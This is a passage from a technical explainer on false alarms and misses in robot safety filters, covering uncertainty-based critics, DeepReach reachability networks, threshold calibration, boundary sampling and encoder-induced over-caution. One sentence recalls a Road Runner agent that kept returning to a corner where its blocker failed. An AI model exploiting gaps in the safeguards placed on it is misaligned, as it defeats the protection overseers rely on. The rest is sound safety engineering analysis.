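| 500 | 6.7% | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The training data contained no failures, so the classifier could fit it by labeling every state safe. Its accuracy of 0.82 may only be the share of test states that weren't failures. The filter's balanced accuracy was 0.50, the same as that of a filter that never blocks.

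The total amount of data doubled from the first row to the last, so the rising share of failures can't explain all of the improvement. But the first ten random runs added only 1% to the data, and the filter's balanced accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.79. Those runs supplied failures and other states that the expert avoided. The drop at 100 runs suggests that chance differences in training affect the individual figures.

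### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

A world model can be badly wrong about states missing from its data. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, a car drives into a forbidden area that never appeared in the training data. The model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place, so a critic trained on these predicted runs would learn that the area is harmless.

Their solution is to count unfamiliar states as failures:

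1. Train five or ten small networks to predict what happens next, each from a different random start.
2. Measure how much their predictions disagree. They tend to agree where there is plenty of data and disagree where there is little.
3. Set a limit on disagreement that few held-out runs of the familiar kind exceed.
4. Treat anything above the limit as a failure, and train the critic to avoid both known failures and unfamiliar states.

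With 50 random runs in the data, this rule cut the filter's miss rate from 30% to 5%. The false-alarm rate, calculated from the published balanced accuracy, rose from about 2% to about 7%. With 500 or more random runs, the rule made no difference to balanced accuracy, because the data had few gaps.

The limit on disagreement acts like a threshold. In another experiment, the researchers left every failure out of the data, so the filter could detect danger only by its unfamiliarity. They then raised and lowered the limit by 0.3.

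| Limit on disagreement | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower by 0.3 | 3% | 15% |
| As calibrated | 5% | 7% |
| Higher by 0.3 | 56% | 1% |

The calibration step limits false alarms only on runs that resemble the recorded ones. Suppose every recorded run passes an obstacle on the left. Passing it on the right may be just as safe, but the networks have no training data there and their predictions disagree, so the filter blocks it. If the filter keeps the robot away from the right side, the robot never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

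The drawback is easier to see in a harder task, where a simulated arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. The table covers 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Time the filter intervened | Runs that failed | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 7% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar states | 38% | 20% | 8% |
| COMBO, which lowers estimates for actions outside the data | 55% | 41% | 12% |

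The rule prevented a third of the remaining failures but intervened five times as often. The extra timeouts suggest that many of those interventions were unnecessary, but some were needed, so the increase isn't a false-alarm rate. With another working policy, failures fell from 51% to 15% while timeouts rose from 7% to 28%.

COMBO intervened even more and prevented no failures. It makes the critic pessimistic about imagined actions unlike those in the data, without measuring how unfamiliar each one is. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' critic, also deliberately pessimistic, did reduce failures, but it could keep learning from new experience, while COMBO had only a fixed set of recorded runs.

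False alarms also depend on how the filter measures unfamiliarity. When Seo and colleagues used a measure that doesn't separate missing data from ordinary randomness, the filter intervened 51% of the time and 28% of the runs timed out. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove these false alarms, because some outcomes stay unpredictable however often the robot repeats an action.

The rule worked well on a real robot playing Jenga. The researchers replayed 50 sequences of actions that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of replays with a filter that guarded only against recorded failures and in 8% with the full method. But all 720 training runs used much the same arrangement of blocks. The researchers say the filter can't reliably judge an entirely different arrangement, although it can detect that the arrangement is unfamiliar. The rule would then treat even harmless moves as unsafe.

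### Uniform sampling in DeepReach

Engineers who know a robot's equations of motion can calculate the value function directly, without recorded runs. The traditional method calculates it at every point of a grid over the state space, which works for up to about five dimensions. With 100 points along each dimension, a five-dimensional grid has 10 billion points, and a nine-dimensional grid has a billion billion.

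DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network. At each training step, it draws random states, measures how far the network's values are from satisfying the equation for the value function, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. In the experiments in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes* (Singh, Feng and Bansal, 2024), each step drew 65,000 states uniformly. This is pure coverage sampling, because every state is equally likely to be drawn whether or not a robot would ever visit it.

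Uniformly sampled points become very sparse as the number of dimensions grows. In two dimensions, 65,000 points are equivalent to a grid with 255 points per side. The same number gives between three and four points per side in nine dimensions, and fewer than two in 40. Drawing new points at each of 100,000 training steps raises the nine-dimensional figure to only about 12 and leaves the 40-dimensional figure below two. The network therefore has to estimate most of the boundary from distant points, and it makes mistakes.

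### Shrinking the safe set until it passes

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct such mistakes by testing the network in simulation:

1. Draw random states and simulate the robot from each one, using the controller that the value function implies.
2. Among the states that led to failure, find the one with the highest learned value.
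3. Raise the threshold to that value, so that only states with higher values count as safe.
4. Draw new states from the smaller set and repeat until none of them fails.

The number of states in each round depends on the guarantee the developer wants. To be almost certain that at most a share ε of the final set is unsafe, the method needs at least

N = (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + 1)

states, where β is the chance that the guarantee is wrong. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, N is 75,683. In practice the method usually finishes in three or four rounds.

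In a demonstration, the researchers deliberately stopped training early, after 8,000 passes instead of 100,000. The simulated car had to avoid a circle with a radius of 25 centimetres. The method raised the threshold from 0 to 0.37, so the corrected filter rejected every state from which the network predicted the car would come within 37 centimetres of the circle. This made up for the poor training but caused many false alarms.

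One large error by an otherwise accurate network can cause many false alarms. Suppose the simulations find 50 failures, 49 with learned values below 0.05 and one with a value of 0.60. The method raises the threshold to 0.60, so every safe state with a learned value between 0.05 and 0.60 becomes a false alarm.

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, allow a few failures to remain and calculate how much this weakens the guarantee. They tested this on a nine-dimensional system of three simulated cars that must not collide. Lowering the guaranteed safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the accepted set from 56% to 81% of the state space. At the lower level, up to 260 per million accepted states might be unsafe, instead of up to 10.

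Both guarantees apply to states drawn at random from the set, but a working policy doesn't visit states at random. It could return to a faulty region repeatedly, as the Road Runner agent did when it found a corner where its blocker failed.

Better training can also recover much of the lost space without changing the sample. DeepReach has to learn both how values change over time and what they are at the end of the period, when they equal the margin. Singh and colleagues built the final values into the formula, so the network no longer had to learn them. On a simulated rocket landing, the set that passed at a safety level of 99.99% grew from 0.4% of the state space to 33.4%. On three other tasks it grew by 6 to 20 percentage points. Every version used the same uniform sampling, so much of DeepReach's extra caution came from learning errors, not the choice of states.

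### Errors that volume-based scores miss

Researchers usually score these networks by volume, drawing states uniformly and measuring how well the learned safe set overlaps with the set that the controller actually keeps safe. In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that such scores can hide serious errors. On a 40-dimensional test system, they also counted the boundary curves in each of 100 two-dimensional slices.

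The table compares four methods. An overlap of 1 would be perfect.

| Method | Overlap with the true set | States called safe that fail | Slices with the wrong number of curves | Slices with no boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 0.927 | 6.6% | 58% | 0% |
| MPC-DeepReach | 0.983 | 0.25% | 72% | 9% |
| Steer2Reach | 0.968 | 2.5% | 62% | 0% |
| Contract2Reach | 0.963 | 3.0% | 27% | 0% |

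MPC-DeepReach had the best scores by volume but the worst boundaries between safe and unsafe states. On some slices, it classified every state as safe or every state as unsafe. These errors barely affected its overall scores because the slices take up so little of the 40-dimensional space.

Such a region could cover half the range of each of the 40 variables and still fill only 1/2⁴⁰ of the space, or about one part in a trillion. Lee and colleagues' volume scores use a million random states, which would almost certainly include none from this region, even though a robot could operate entirely within it.

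The table shows each method at the learning rate (a training setting) that gave it the best overlap. Averaged over several learning rates, MPC-DeepReach had the wrong number of curves on 52% of slices and Contract2Reach on 37%, so the gap between them is smaller than it appears in the table. Contract2Reach also labeled more failing states as safe. Which method is safer in use depends on where the robot operates, which neither kind of score measures.

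### Sampling near the boundary

Contract2Reach draws more training states near the boundary. It takes one state that the network classifies as safe and one that it classifies as unsafe, then tests the point halfway between them. It keeps the half of the line on which the label changes and repeats until it reaches the boundary. This resembles uncertainty sampling for text filters. But Contract2Reach also changes how the network learns its values, so the comparison above doesn't show how much the sampling contributed.

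Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, compared boundary and random sampling more directly. In their simulation, one racing drone tries to overtake another on the way to a gate. They started with a learned value function and corrected it by simulating a small number of extra runs. One version started these runs from states whose values were closest to zero, and the other started them from random states.

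Both versions needed a similar number of runs to meet the stopping rule, partly because the rule also depends on a separate group of about 100 labelled states, which was chosen the same way for both. The set from boundary sampling tended to have fewer false alarms and fewer misses. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times and left out attempts that took more than 70 rounds. They let only two to four of the system's 12 dimensions vary at a time, so boundary sampling's advantage may not carry over to the full problem.

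Their method can change the shape of the safe set, while Lin and Bansal's methods can only move the threshold. This mattered most in situations unlikely to have appeared in the value function's training, where no threshold gave a good match. However, their method gave a weaker guarantee. In two dimensions it limited errors to about 10%, while the strictest threshold-based result limited them to 1% or less but used the most samples. The 10% limit covers both false alarms and misses, whereas the threshold-based guarantee covers only misses, the unsafe states that the set includes by mistake.

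Like uncertainty sampling, boundary sampling overlooks dangerous regions that the network confidently calls safe, so some random or uniform samples are still necessary.

### Caution that comes from the representation

A filter can also be too cautious when its sample is adequate, because the model has discarded information the filter needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and a block appears in a different place in each run. The data came from 3,000 runs of random pushes, and about 17% of the recorded actions led to a collision.

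The filter doesn't work on the camera image itself. An encoder first turns the image and the ball's position and speed into a list of numbers, called a latent. The researchers compared three encoders trained on the same runs:

- The planner's encoder learned to predict what happens next, without safety labels.
- The joint encoder learned the same task and also learned to predict the safety labels.
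- The separate encoder learned only from the safety labels.

They trained the same kind of classifier on each latent and set its threshold to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it blocks the push only in the dangerous scene.

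| Encoder | Safe actions refused | Pairs separated | Collisions with the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's | 30% | 0% | 15% | 39% |
| Joint | 32% | 10% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate | 16% | 86% | 3% | 72% |

The planner's encoder received images that showed the block, but its output didn't preserve the block's position. The filter therefore received almost identical inputs for both scenes in a pair and had to allow or refuse both. Neither changing the threshold nor training the classifier on more examples can separate such a pair. The joint encoder did little better, even though it had trained on the safety labels.

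The 2% limit on misses also didn't show which dangerous actions were missed, because it applied to all of them together. Most involved the walls, which stay in place. The filter with the planner's encoder met the limit overall but accepted 15% of the pushes that were dangerous only because of the block.

Mootz and colleagues measured this effect without training a classifier by grouping similar latents and actions into cells. If a cell contains ten dangerous actions and 90 safe ones, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all 100 to stop the ten. The overlap is the share of all safe actions that lie in such mixed cells, and the researchers prove that this is the lowest false-alarm rate such a filter can have without missing a dangerous action in the data. With 900 cells, the overlap was 96–97% for the planner's encoder, 94–96% for the joint one and 44–46% for the separate one.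 Real classifiers refused far fewer safe actions than this because they can make finer distinctions.

A classifier that received the exact positions of the ball and the block still refused 26% of safe actions, more than the one with the separate encoder, so missing information isn't the whole explanation. The form of the information apparently matters too, since a small classifier may struggle to tell from raw coordinates whether the ball will hit something. When the researchers allowed the filters to miss 20% of dangerous actions, all three refused about 4% of safe ones, so the choice of encoder mattered only for stricter filters.

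The results come from one simulated maze, and the 2% limit applies to random pushes like those in the data. The planner chooses its pushes to reach a goal, so its miss rate could be different. With the separate encoder, 6% of the planner's runs ended against a wall, compared with 1% or fewer for the other two. But those two often stopped the ball before it made much progress.
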